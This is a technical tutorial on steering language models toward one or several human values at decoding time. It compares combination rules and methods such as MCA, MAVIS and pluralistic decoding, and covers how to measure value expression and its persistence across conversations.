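1. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a final test set. In both, include questions that have nothing to do with the value, because side effects may appear there.
2. Start with no intervention and record target expression, answer quality and KL divergence from the base.
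3. Test the value prompt alone, which is $g = 1$ when the base is the unprompted model. Any stronger setting has to improve on this.
4. Sweep the strength on the tuning set, for example through 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, with the same sampling settings throughout.
5. Plot target expression against quality, with one point for each strength. Discard any strength that another beats on both.
6. Choose the weakest strength that expresses the value enough, within a loss of quality fixed before the sweep.
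7. At that strength, try steering only some tokens. Keep the restriction if it preserves the target and improves quality or saves computation.
8. Fix every setting, then run the final test once.

Suppose a sweep gave these results.

| g | Answers expressing the value | Factual questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 45% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 79% |
| 2 | 66% | 76% |
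| 3 | 65% | 61% |

An operator who needs the value in at least 55% of answers and will accept a loss of two points on factual questions would choose a strength of 1.5. A strength of 3 is worse than 2 on both measures. But with 200 factual questions, each accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the sweep can't reliably separate 1.5 from 2 on factual accuracy. Using more questions and comparing the settings question by question would both help. The setting that scores best in a sweep usually owes a little of its score to chance, so the final test needs prompts that weren't used to choose the setting.

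## Steering toward several values at once

An operator may want an answer about the family business to respect both tradition and self-direction. This means combining two value-conditioned distributions, by either averaging or multiplying their probabilities. The two methods give quite different answers.

### Averaging or multiplying

Write $p_i$ for the distribution under value $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, with weights that add up to one. The mixture and the geometric mean are

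$$p_{\text{mix}}(y) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y), \qquad p_{\text{geo}}(y) \propto \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

Suppose the next token is "duty", "choice" or "discuss".

| | duty | choice | discuss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tradition | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.350 |
| Self-direction | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.350 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.503 |
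| Mixture, 0.7 on tradition | 0.435 | 0.215 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean, 0.7 on tradition | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.473 |

Sampling from the equal mixture is the same as flipping a coin to decide which distribution to draw from, so both positions appear across many samples. The geometric mean makes "discuss" the most likely token by far, although it ranks first under neither value. A product is small if any factor is small, so a token gets a high probability only if it is reasonably likely under both values. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains the equally weighted product intuitively as proportional to the chance of drawing the same token from every distribution at once.

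Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that the mixture minimises the weighted KL divergence from the value-conditioned distributions to the result. This divergence is large when the result nearly rules out a token that one value makes likely. The geometric mean minimises the divergence in the other direction, which is large when the result often produces a token that one value nearly rules out.

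Methods that add log-probabilities therefore combine values geometrically. Tilting the base distribution toward two values at strengths $g_1$ and $g_2$ gives a result proportional to $p^{1-g_1-g_2}\, p_1^{g_1}\, p_2^{g_2}$. If the strengths add up to one, the base drops out and leaves a weighted geometric mean of $p_1$ and $p_2$. If an operator steers toward both self-direction and tradition, using each value's prompt as the negative branch for the other, the two contrasts are exact opposites and cancel at equal strengths.

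### Single tokens and whole answers

Most systems combine distributions one token at a time. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for several models, in which each model computes its next-token distribution and the program draws from the weighted average. Keeping the weights fixed at every token makes answers change sides more often than a whole-answer mixture would, as in the family-business example.

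An operator can keep each answer to one position by choosing a single value at random before the answer begins, with the mixture weights as probabilities, and sampling every token from that value's distribution. This samples exactly from the mixture of whole-answer distributions and needs no extra branches.

The geometric mean has no such shortcut. Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with GPT-2, a model from 2019. They gave it two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the next-token probabilities, hoping to get physicists who are also authors. This gave more weight to "a great guy" and less to "Carl Sagan" than multiplying the probabilities of whole completions did. Tokens such as "a" and "my" are likely after both openings, so they get a high product early, before it is clear how the sentence will continue.

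They then scored the 200 completions under an opening that directly specified a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion product and 0.090 with the token-level product. For human values, the equivalent of "a great guy" would be an opening such as "This is a difficult decision", which is likely under every value but doesn't express any particular one.

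Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to approximate the whole-answer product. In their larger tests, products and similar rules gave more accurate answers than averaging probabilities. Accuracy is a natural measure for questions with one right answer, but higher accuracy is not a reason to prefer a product when the aim is to preserve disagreement.

### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

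Whether to average or multiply depends on what the operator wants from the combination. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model that serves people with different values.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, such as by giving the cases for both duty and choice in one reply. Neither operation guarantees this. A mixture preserves both positions across samples, but each sample may contain only one, and a geometric mean may produce a vague answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and training a model to combine them into one. Somebody must still decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor decision can lead to false balance.

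Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a requested perspective, which can include several values. Tilting and geometric combination suit this aim because every token must fit the whole request. One risk is stereotyping people whose views are more varied than the label suggests.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. A whole-answer mixture suits this aim if its weights match the share of the population holding each value, and each value-conditioned distribution matches the answers of the people it represents. Sampling settings can undo the match. For example, always choosing the top token from the equal mixture above produces "discuss" every time. Matching a population also reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

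The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) is organised around the same three aims and adds the question of whose judgments define success: those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* separates goals that people may trade against one another from constraints that should always hold. A weighted combination suits only the goals, because a large enough weight on something else can always override a constraint. A filter that excludes tokens regardless of the weights suits constraints better.

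### Contrasting prompts for each objective

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduces MCA, an early method for steering toward several objectives without training the language model. MCA builds a pair of prompts for each objective.

1. Sample several answers to a question and score them with a reward model for the objective.
2. Show a language model the highest-scoring answers as examples to get still better ones, and the lowest-scoring answers to get still worse ones.
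3. Keep the extremes and repeat. The range of scores settled after about three rounds.
4. Give a stronger language model the best and worst answers to a few questions, and ask it for one instruction that encourages the good answers and another that encourages the bad ones.

During generation, MCA scores each token by

$$\log \sum_i w_i\, \frac{p_i^+(y)}{p_i^-(y)}$$

where $p_i^+$ comes from the encouraging prompt for objective $i$ and $p_i^-$ from the discouraging one. A plausibility mask removes tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top token.

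MCA sums the ratios before taking the logarithm, so it averages them instead of multiplying them. In the example, if each value's distribution serves as the other's negative branch, the ratios are 12 and 1/12 for "duty", 1/12 and 12 for "choice", and 1 and 1 for "discuss". With equal weights, the three tokens get probabilities of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. One very high ratio is enough to promote a token, so MCA nearly eliminates "discuss", the compromise that a geometric mean would favour.

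Fu and colleagues tested Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, which are broader or more stylistic targets than Schwartz's values. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.61 between their scores across Phi-2's answers on the two datasets. Varying the weights produced a Pareto front, the set of results where no other setting improves one score without lowering the other. When Fu and colleagues removed the discouraging prompts and only mixed the encouraged distributions, every point on the new front was worse.

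Steering Phi-2 toward one objective at a time raised its helpfulness score from 1.43 to 1.76 and its harmlessness score from −0.53 to −0.20 on one dataset. The gains were smaller for a Llama model already trained on the objectives. Its helpfulness score rose from 2.68 to 2.86 and its harmlessness score from 2.77 to 2.80. Reward models both guided the search for prompts and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect quirks of the reward models.

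### One value function per objective

Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, replace the prompts with learned value functions, one for each objective. The user supplies weights $\lambda_m$ that add up to one. At each step the program takes the base model's most likely tokens and computes

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\eta} \sum_m \lambda_m V_m(y)\right)$$

where $V_m(y)$ predicts how well the finished answer will score on objective $m$ if $y$ comes next, and a smaller $\eta$ means stronger steering. Changing the weights requires no retraining, and adding an objective requires only one more value function.

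The formula extends the whole-answer rule for a single reward, $p_m^* \propto p\, e^{R_m/\eta}$. For the weighted sum of rewards, the same rule gives

$$p\, e^{\sum_m \lambda_m R_m/\eta} = \prod_m \left(p\, e^{R_m/\eta}\right)^{\lambda_m} \propto \prod_m (p_m^*)^{\lambda_m}$$

since the weights add up to one. MAVIS therefore aims for a geometric mean of models, each of which pursues one objective.

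Adding the objectives' scores gives the exact result for finished answers, but adding their value functions does not. An exact $V_m$ assumes that the rest of the answer will be steered toward objective $m$ alone, and there may be no single ending that scores as well on every objective as the value functions predict. Suppose token $a$ leads with equal chance to an ending that scores 3 on tradition and 0 on self-direction, or to one with those scores reversed. Token $b$ always leads to an ending that scores 2 on both. With $\eta = 1$, both value functions assign $\ln((e^3+1)/2)$, or 2.36, to $a$ and 2 to $b$. But with equal weights, every ending after $a$ has a combined score of 1.5, compared with 2 after $b$. If the base model makes the two tokens equally likely, $a$ has a 59% chance of being chosen under the MAVIS formula and a 38% chance under the exact rule. As in the physicists example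 with the token-level product, the sum can favour an opening that has good endings for each value but none that is good for both.

Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using TinyLlama, a much smaller model, for the value functions. MAVIS's Pareto fronts lay further out than those of MOD and RSoup, which fine-tune one model per objective, and matched or exceeded those of MORLHF, which trains a new model for every set of weights. These comparisons are somewhat biased toward MAVIS, because the researchers kept training its value functions until it beat the baselines' average reward on the test prompts at a similar or lower KL divergence.

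A separate comparison used equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, with Qwen 2.5 72B judging answers to 100 prompts in both orders.

| Baseline | How it uses the weights | MAVIS win rate, 7B | MAVIS win rate, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOD | Combines the outputs of one fine-tuned model per objective | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| RSoup | Averages the parameters of those models | 67.5% | 62.0% |
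| MOODPO | Trains one model to read the weights in its prompt | 35.5% | 62.0% |

MAVIS lost clearly to MOODPO on the smaller model. Carleton and colleagues reply that MOODPO's front matched theirs at only one point there, and that changing its weights gave much poorer control over the output. That reply matters less if an operator needs only one fixed balance. PARM uses a single value model that takes the weights as input. When steering toward each value alone, MAVIS had a 36% higher helpfulness reward and a 22% higher harmlessness reward than PARM. At equal weights, however, the judge preferred MAVIS 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie with 100 prompts.

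### Pluralistic decoding

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, combine perspectives instead of objectives. Each perspective $a$ comes with written feedback, such as a comment from a legal annotator, and adding that feedback to the prompt gives a distribution $p_a$. Their pluralistic decoding scores each token by

$$\sum_a H(p_a)\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_a(y) - \alpha \log p(y)\right]$$

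where $H$ is entropy, $p$ is the distribution without feedback and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The bracket is classifier-free guidance, and summing the brackets makes the combination geometric.

Luo and colleagues want the method to strengthen minority views, but both parts of the formula can work against this. If the equal mixture is used as the distribution without feedback, the probability of "discuss" in the example rises to 0.66, which is even higher than the 0.50 from the geometric mean. The entropy weights also give confident perspectives less influence. A distribution of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.15, while each distribution in the example has an entropy of 0.82, so a firmly held minority view would get less than a fifth of the weight of an undecided one.

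The experiments compared this with activation steering based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal state as many features, most of them inactive at any moment. For GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, the table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answer probabilities and people's answers (lower is better). For the two legal tasks, it shows the F1 score on the positive class, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms (higher is better).

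| Task and model | No feedback | Pluralistic decoding | Activation steering | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.345 | 0.245 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Survey questions, Gemma 2 9B | 0.414 | 0.239 | 0.289 | 0.318 |
| Hate speech, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 | 23.7 | 30.4 | 28.9 |
| Hate speech, Gemma 2 9B | 36.8 | 77.7 | 21.4 | 15.2 |
| Misinformation, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 18.7 | 16.9 | 16.7 |
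| Misinformation, Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 17.3 |

Pluralistic decoding outperformed steering in five of the six comparisons, but it had far more information. It received all the available feedback for each test question, while steering used only 50 examples to build its vectors. Combining the methods never beat the better one alone. Luo and colleagues suspect this is because steering moved the model's internal states too far from those it learned in training.

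The comparison with no feedback doesn't isolate the formula's effect either, since the feedback alone could account for much of the improvement. A plain average of the same prompted distributions would be the right control. Luo and colleagues read the probabilities of answer labels such as "Yes" and "No", so the results don't show whether the method can write a coherent paragraph that reflects several perspectives.

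### Why weights on paper are not weights in the text

Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 may not produce answers that are 70% about one value and 30% about the other. One reason is that one value's prompt may shift the probabilities more than the other's. Suppose the self-direction prompt has a weak effect and gives (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) instead of (0.05, 0.60, 0.35). The equally weighted geometric mean with tradition is then (0.47, 0.15, 0.39), so "duty" is about three times as likely as "choice". *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when steering toward five values at different intensities. The strong positive targets dominated, and the weaker or opposing ones had less effect than requested.

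Values also overlap, so steering toward one can move the model toward another. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* measured this overlap for activation steering with four values found in questions about climate policy. The vectors that steered successfully had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. At a similarity of 0.8, requesting weights of 0.7 and 0.3 moves the model by 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.94 along the first vector and 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86 along the second. These shifts are nearly equal, even though the operator gave the first value more than twice the weight of the second.

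The paper corrects for this by solving for the coefficients that give the requested movement. In this example, the coefficients are 1.28 and −0.72, so the program must subtract the second vector even though the operator wants some of that value. The correction raised the net steering effect (the target's gain minus the average gain of the other values) from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) steers toward a user's top two Schwartz values by simply adding their vectors.

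*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) examines how a change in one value coincides with changes in others. Chen and Shen wrote scenarios for 12 countries and 11 areas of social life and paired them with actions that express or suppress a value, producing 29,568 items. Four models rated the actions before and after an intervention, and they converted the ratings into scores for Schwartz's ten values. The interventions were prompts with two, four or eight examples and, for one model, two kinds of fine-tuning. The targets were more security, less power, less stimulation and less hedonism.

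The "tax" summarises how strongly the changes in different values correlate across items. A stronger correlation means a higher tax, even when the other value moves in a welcome direction. The tax also differs from average spillover, because it would not reflect a rise in another value that was the same on every item.

With prompts, the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, while the gain on the target ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. Prompting GPT-4o-mini toward security and Qwen3-4B away from power both gave a gain of 0.07, but the taxes were 0.15 and 0.11. Conformity, tradition and security often had the strongest links to other values, and their ratings also shifted more toward the extremes.

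The links may be weak in absolute terms. The published formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's correlation with itself, so the reported figures presumably exclude those correlations. If so, a tax of 0.12 means that the changes in two values typically have a correlation of only about 0.04.

*Steering Geometry* tested whether the overlap between steering vectors follows Schwartz's theory. It used a version of the circle with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, which predicts a cosine similarity of 0.95 between neighbours and −1 between opposites. The researchers built vectors for each value from contrasting answers to the same questions, subtracted the average of all the vectors, and compared the resulting similarities with the predictions.

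The best method reached a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory on the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.33 on the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what most people use. Vectors optimised directly to produce the desired answers steered toward their targets about as well, but their correlations with the theory were near zero. The linear correlation for the best result was also 0.51, so the theory accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity. Schwartz's circle can therefore suggest which side effects to look for, but not how much to adjust the weights to correct them.

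Subtracting the average vector may also explain why this partial circle appears despite the heavy overlap in the climate study. If steering toward any value makes a model more opinionated in general, all the vectors share a component that ordinary steering keeps, and the circle appears only once that component is subtracted.

Chen and Shen used prompts and fine-tuning, and *Steering Geometry* used activation steering, so their results apply only indirectly to token reweighting. The same overlap could arise with reweighting, because a prompt for any value may raise the probability of words such as "should" and "important". Comparing the log-probabilities under each value prompt with those of the unprompted model would keep this shared increase and add it again for every value requested. Comparing them instead with the average log-probabilities under a wide range of value prompts would remove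 much of it.

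## Measuring whether the output expresses the target value

To choose a steering strength, or weights for several values, we need a way to tell whether an answer expresses the target value, but there is no answer key. An answer about the family business can praise tradition in its first sentence and recommend leaving in its last, and whether it counts as traditional depends on the scoring method.

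### An evaluation procedure

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a method of steering toward tradition works.

1. Define the target and its opposite in one sentence each before generating anything. Here the opposite is self-direction.
2. Choose questions that played no part in building or tuning the method. Include some that put tradition at stake, some that involve other values and some with a single correct answer.
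3. Generate a steered and an unsteered answer to each question, with the same sampling settings and length limit. Also generate answers with the value prompt alone.
4. Hide which answer is which, put each pair in random order and ask a judge which answer supports tradition more. Allow ties, and judge each pair several times with the order redrawn.
5. Ask the judge about the same pairs again, once for each value that steering should have left alone.
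6. Score fluency and relevance separately from the value, count refusals and check the factual answers.
7. Steer toward self-direction and repeat steps 3 to 6.
8. Give people a random sample of the pairs and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

Step 5 detects methods that only make answers more opinionated, because they raise the scores for every value. Step 7 matters because steering toward self-direction has little room to show an effect in a model that already strongly supports it. Steering that model toward tradition is the harder and more informative test.

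### What each instrument can show

A questionnaire gives the model fixed statements or multiple-choice questions. It takes few resources to run, and researchers can compare the results with surveys of people. *VALUEFLOW* lists three weaknesses of questionnaires: the answers depend on the wording of the items, the items cover few real situations, and the model may have seen them in training. Token reweighting adds another problem because a multiple-choice answer is often a single token, so steering can change it directly without changing the advice the model gives in a full paragraph.

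A classifier trained on labelled text can score thousands of open-ended answers and always gives the same text the same score. But it may have learned to recognise vocabulary. A method that promotes typical words, as SWAI does, would then score well without changing what the answers recommend. A classifier that supplied the steering signal should never also provide the final score.

A probe can detect information that the text doesn't express, so a high probe score doesn't show that a reader would notice the value. Token reweighting doesn't change the model's internal states for a given text, so the probe has to read the finished answer in a separate run.

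Scores for probes and classifiers also need to be compared with a baseline. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, a probe that detects whether a climate question involves factual accuracy has an F1 score of 0.93. Answering "yes" every time would score higher, about 0.96, because 91.4% of the questions carry this label. The probe for social justice is more useful even though it scores only 0.65, because always answering "yes" would score 0.43.

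A language model can judge a whole answer against a written definition of any value. The verdicts vary with the choice of model, the wording of the instruction and the order of the answers. Human raters are the right authority on what a human reader takes an answer to express, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree about values.

All of these instruments can count an answer that only names a value as one that acts on it. *VALUEFLOW* prompted models to answer as a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, then asked whether they would give up a luxury to donate to charity. Qwen3-32B chose to donate, explaining that its values demanded acting against the interests of the people it was close to. The answer states the requested attitude but makes the choice a generous person would make. A judge should therefore score the choice separately from the reasons.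 Even a choice that matches the target value is only text, and finding out what a model would do with access to someone's bank account requires a test in which it carries out a task.

### Scoring intensity by ranking

The usual way to score intensity is to ask a model for a number. *VALUEFLOW* tested this by having several models rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value from −10 (strongly opposes) to +10 (strongly supports). It compared these ratings with scores derived from rankings, in which the models only had to put texts in order.

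| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts that some models scored positive and others negative | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

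Ranking is better on every measure, though the models still disagreed on the sign of the score for 29% of texts.

The first of the full system's three parts is HIVES, an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts about related values lie close together. It covers four theories, which are Schwartz's values, moral foundations, duties and human rights. Seven language models voted on where each training text belonged, and people settled the unclear cases. Training then pulled together texts that shared both a category and a stance for or against it. A second training stage linked the four theories through 274 generic situations, such as stealing food to help a hungry person. HIVES identifies which values a text concerns, but it doesn't supply the intensity score.

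To measure intensity, the researchers built a database of up to 10,000 texts for each of 32 values. Five language models compared the texts in pairs, with 30 comparisons started from each text, and a statistical model turned the results into scores from −10 to +10. For benevolence, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scored +8.5 and one about not helping an old lady up scored −7.5. People reviewed any score that at least two of seven models labeled implausible. The researchers fitted each value separately, so a 6 for tradition and a 6 for security don't represent equal strength.

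To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it among five texts from the database, chosen to cover the whole scale. It does this three times with different texts. The Plackett–Luce model, which also produced the database scores, gives a ranking $\pi$ of $k$ texts with scores $\theta$ the probability

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{\theta_{\pi_l}}}$$

This method treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the top text from the full set, then of the next from those that remain, and so on. It keeps the database scores fixed and gives the new answer the score that makes the observed rankings most likely.

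Suppose the five texts have scores of 8, 4, 0, −4 and −8, and the judge ranks the answer just below the text at 4. Only the first three choices involve the answer. The likelihood is highest at the score where the answer's probabilities of being chosen in those three choices add up to 1. A score of 2.0 gives probabilities of about 0.002, 0.118 and 0.880, so the answer scores 2.0. A final calibration step can adjust this score and keeps it within the scale.

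In a human evaluation, 25 people gave about 2,000 ratings and completed about 1,500 ranking tasks. The database scores differed from the human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings from four individual models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. When people chose between two texts, they agreed with the database 85.3% of the time.

This method takes 15,000 judge calls to score 500 answers on Schwartz's ten values. A single number also can't distinguish an answer that argues both sides of a question from one that never mentions the value, because a judge could place either in the middle of the ranking.

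### How far prompts control intensity

*VALUEFLOW* used this scale to test how precisely a prompt can set the strength of a value. It gave ten models 500 questions and told them to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of the 32 values. All the models are at least a year old.

Answers from Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted least, especially when the models were told to reject a value. Answers from Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most in both directions. Gemma 3 was also the judge, which could have inflated its result. A comparison of judges found only modest differences, but it covered unsteered answers. A second kind of prompt, which showed the model three texts that a user had supposedly written or agreed with, produced a similar ranking of the models but less extreme answers.

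Results varied as much between values as between models. Hedonism scores rose when the researchers prompted for hedonism but were hard to lower. Security scores were already high, so they mostly moved down. Conformity scores hardly changed. The table shows average scores when the researchers steered a value directly and when they steered two related values instead.

| Value | Prompted against it | Prompted toward it | Related values, against | Related values, toward |
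| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 | −3.7 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 | −1.7 | 7.5 |
| Face (public image) | 5.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

Prompts against conformity still produced answers that supported it, with a score of 4.7. Prompts against its two components, following rules and not upsetting other people, lowered the score to −1.7, so the models could write against conformity when prompted differently. An operator who contrasts "values conformity" with "rejects conformity" may have little difference to amplify. Scoring answers to each prompt alone would reveal this before any steering.

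The intensity score alone doesn't distinguish a model that refuses the task from one that attempts it and fails. Refusals were most common when the prompt asked a model to reject a value strongly. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused to speak against benevolence or universalism. Phi-4 rarely refused, but its scores moved just as little. For example, when Phi-4 was asked the charity question in the role of someone who rejects the well-being of those close to them, it suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury.

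### Net steering effect

Pairwise judgments suit a simpler question: did steering raise the target more than it raised everything else? *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* defines the net steering effect (NSE) for target value $i$ among $K$ values as

$$\text{NSE}_i = W_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} W_j$$

where $W_j$ is the share of comparisons in which the steered answer places more emphasis on value $j$ than the unsteered one, with each tie counting as half a win. The first term is the target effect and the second is the spillover. Steering that changes nothing gives 50% for both and an NSE of zero.

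The researchers took 1,255 climate questions from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. They had a language model label the questions on 12 values, then merged the values into four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics (obligations to later generations and ecosystems). The main test used activation steering on Llama 3.2 3B with 200 questions, and smaller tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. DeepSeek-Chat judged each pair three times in random order, and the majority verdict counted. Contrastive decoding produced only repetitive fragments.

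These are the results for the best method on the 3B model, in which the researchers corrected the steering vectors for overlap.

| Target | Target effect | Spillover | NSE (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 48.8% | 16 |
| Technology and economics | 53.0% | 39.6% | 13 |
| Social justice | 60.5% | 37.2% | 23 |
| Future ethics | 48.8% | 46.0% | 3 |

For social justice, the NSE is about 23 points (60.5% minus 37.2%). The target effect is 10.5 points above the neutral 50%, and the spillover is 12.8 points below it, so more than half of the NSE comes from reduced emphasis on the other three values. An operator who wants to add social justice without otherwise changing the answer would not get that result here.

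About half of all verdicts in the main experiment were ties. If that held for this row, the 60.5% would mean that the steered answer won 35.5% of comparisons and lost 14.5%. With 200 questions, the target effect would then have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the increase in emphasis on social justice is unlikely to be due to chance.

The NSE can be positive even when the steered answers emphasise the target value slightly less often than the unsteered ones do. This happened in the row for future ethics because the other values fell further. Averaging the spillover can also hide large changes. If one untouched value rose to 70% and another fell to 30%, their average would be 50%, the same as if neither had changed. Anyone reporting an NSE should therefore also give the win rate for every value.

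The choice of questions also affects the results. With the same method, the NSE averaged 21.5 points on questions that already involved the target value and 8.2 points on the rest. Two teams could report very different results for the same method only because one chose more relevant questions.

Emphasizing a value is also different from supporting it. The judge had to choose the answer that put more emphasis on a value, so an answer that argued at length against social justice could win. *VALUEFLOW* avoids this problem by ranking texts from most supportive to most opposing.

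### How well judges agree

The researchers behind the climate study had GPT-4o repeat 7,200 of DeepSeek's comparisons. The two judges gave the same verdict (steered, unsteered or tie) 59.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. The study reports a kappa of 0.393, which implies a chance agreement of about 33%. The judges' agreement was therefore only about 39% of the way from chance to perfect. Ties explain part of the disagreement, but when neither judge called a tie, they still chose opposite answers 27% of the time.

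The wording of the question had a similar effect. The researchers asked DeepSeek to compare corrected and uncorrected steering on 50 items, using three versions of the question. It chose the corrected answer on 20 items when asked which answer emphasises the value more, 24 when asked which expresses it more strongly, and 33 when asked which prioritises it. Rewording the question can therefore change which method DeepSeek prefers, though these counts can't be used to judge which method is better, because the researchers deliberately balanced the sample.

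Average scores vary less between judges than individual verdicts do. On 50 questions, the best method's NSE was 15.25 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 15.42 with GPT-4o. On the full set of 200 questions, the benefit of correcting the vectors was 9.5 points with a third judge, Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 8.1 with DeepSeek. Random errors pull win rates toward 50%, so they usually make a real effect look smaller without creating a false one.

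The judges agreed less closely on other methods. One method scored 1.5 points with DeepSeek and 8.1 with GPT-4o, a gap larger than many of the differences between methods, so a small lead from one judge is weak evidence. The study also had humans validate the pairwise judgments, but all the figures above come from model judges, and averaging their scores can't remove a bias they share.

### Whether the effect lasts through a conversation

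Most tests of steering score one answer to one question. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio and colleagues instead ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and a simulated user, Gemma 4 31B. They wrote ten scenarios, five that set self-direction against security and five that set universalism against power. The assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B.

They steered the assistant in four ways:

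- a system prompt that names the target value;
- the same kind of prompt with reminders, which the program adds when a judge model detects drift;
- a vector added to the internal states at a fixed strength;
- a vector whose strength falls when the model already leans toward the target.

In three conditions, the assistant was unsteered and the user pushed toward one value, the other, or neither. In four more, the user and the assistant each had a target value, either the same one or opposite ones. Each of these four was run with four steering methods, so there were 19 combinations in total. Across three models and ten scenarios, this gives 570 configurations, each run five times.

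After every turn, probes scored the conversation for both values, and the difference between the two standardised scores measured how far the model leaned toward one value over the other. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, the probes would score the text expressing it higher 82% to 84% of the time. Liscio and colleagues trained the probes on individual texts and did not check their conversation scores against human judgments.

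In 39 of the 48 cases where the user and the assistant pushed in opposite directions, the average score favoured the value that the unsteered model already leaned toward. It made little difference whether the user or the assistant was pushing toward that value. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias usually determines which side prevails.

That conclusion depends on how a win is defined. The score measures where the model ends up, but an operator also wants to know how far steering moved it. A prompt could shift a model a long way toward security and still count as a loss if the model started far enough on the other side of zero. The zero point also depends on the texts used to train the probe, so a score just above zero doesn't mean a reader would see a preference for self-direction. The result does show that steering against a model's leaning often fails to reverse it.

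Early effects often faded in later turns. When a system prompt pushed Qwen toward self-direction and the user pushed toward security, the score fell from 2.10 after the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Anyone who scored only the first answer would have judged the prompt a clear success on Qwen. Llama 70B's score declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama 8B's held steady.

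The prompt wearing off can explain only part of that decline. Over the whole conversation, Qwen's score fell by 1.96 with the prompt, but it also fell by 1.18 when the user pushed toward security and nobody steered the assistant. About 60% of the decline would therefore have happened without the prompt. Any test of lasting effects needs to compare every turn with the same turn in an unsteered conversation.

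Some effects reversed even when the system prompt and the user promoted the same value. When both pushed Llama 8B toward power, the model moved that way for three or four turns, then drifted back and favoured universalism by the seventh. Reminders kept it favouring power here, but they did no better than the plain prompt in the conversations about self-direction and security.

Activation steering reverted less, but it could make the model's answers less coherent. When a fixed vector and the user both pushed Qwen toward security, the probe score changed by only 0.06 between the first and last turns. But the model had fallen into repetitive loops, and its answers scored 25 out of 100 for coherence, as rated by another model, compared with 80 when only the user pushed toward security. Steering toward self-direction left coherence at about 86 to 88, so testing only that direction would have missed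 the failure, as would measuring only the value.

*VALUEFLOW* found a similar fade over 100 turns. When Gemma 3 and Qwen3-32B were told only in the first turn to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, their answers gradually drifted toward neutral with either instruction. Rejection faded slightly faster.

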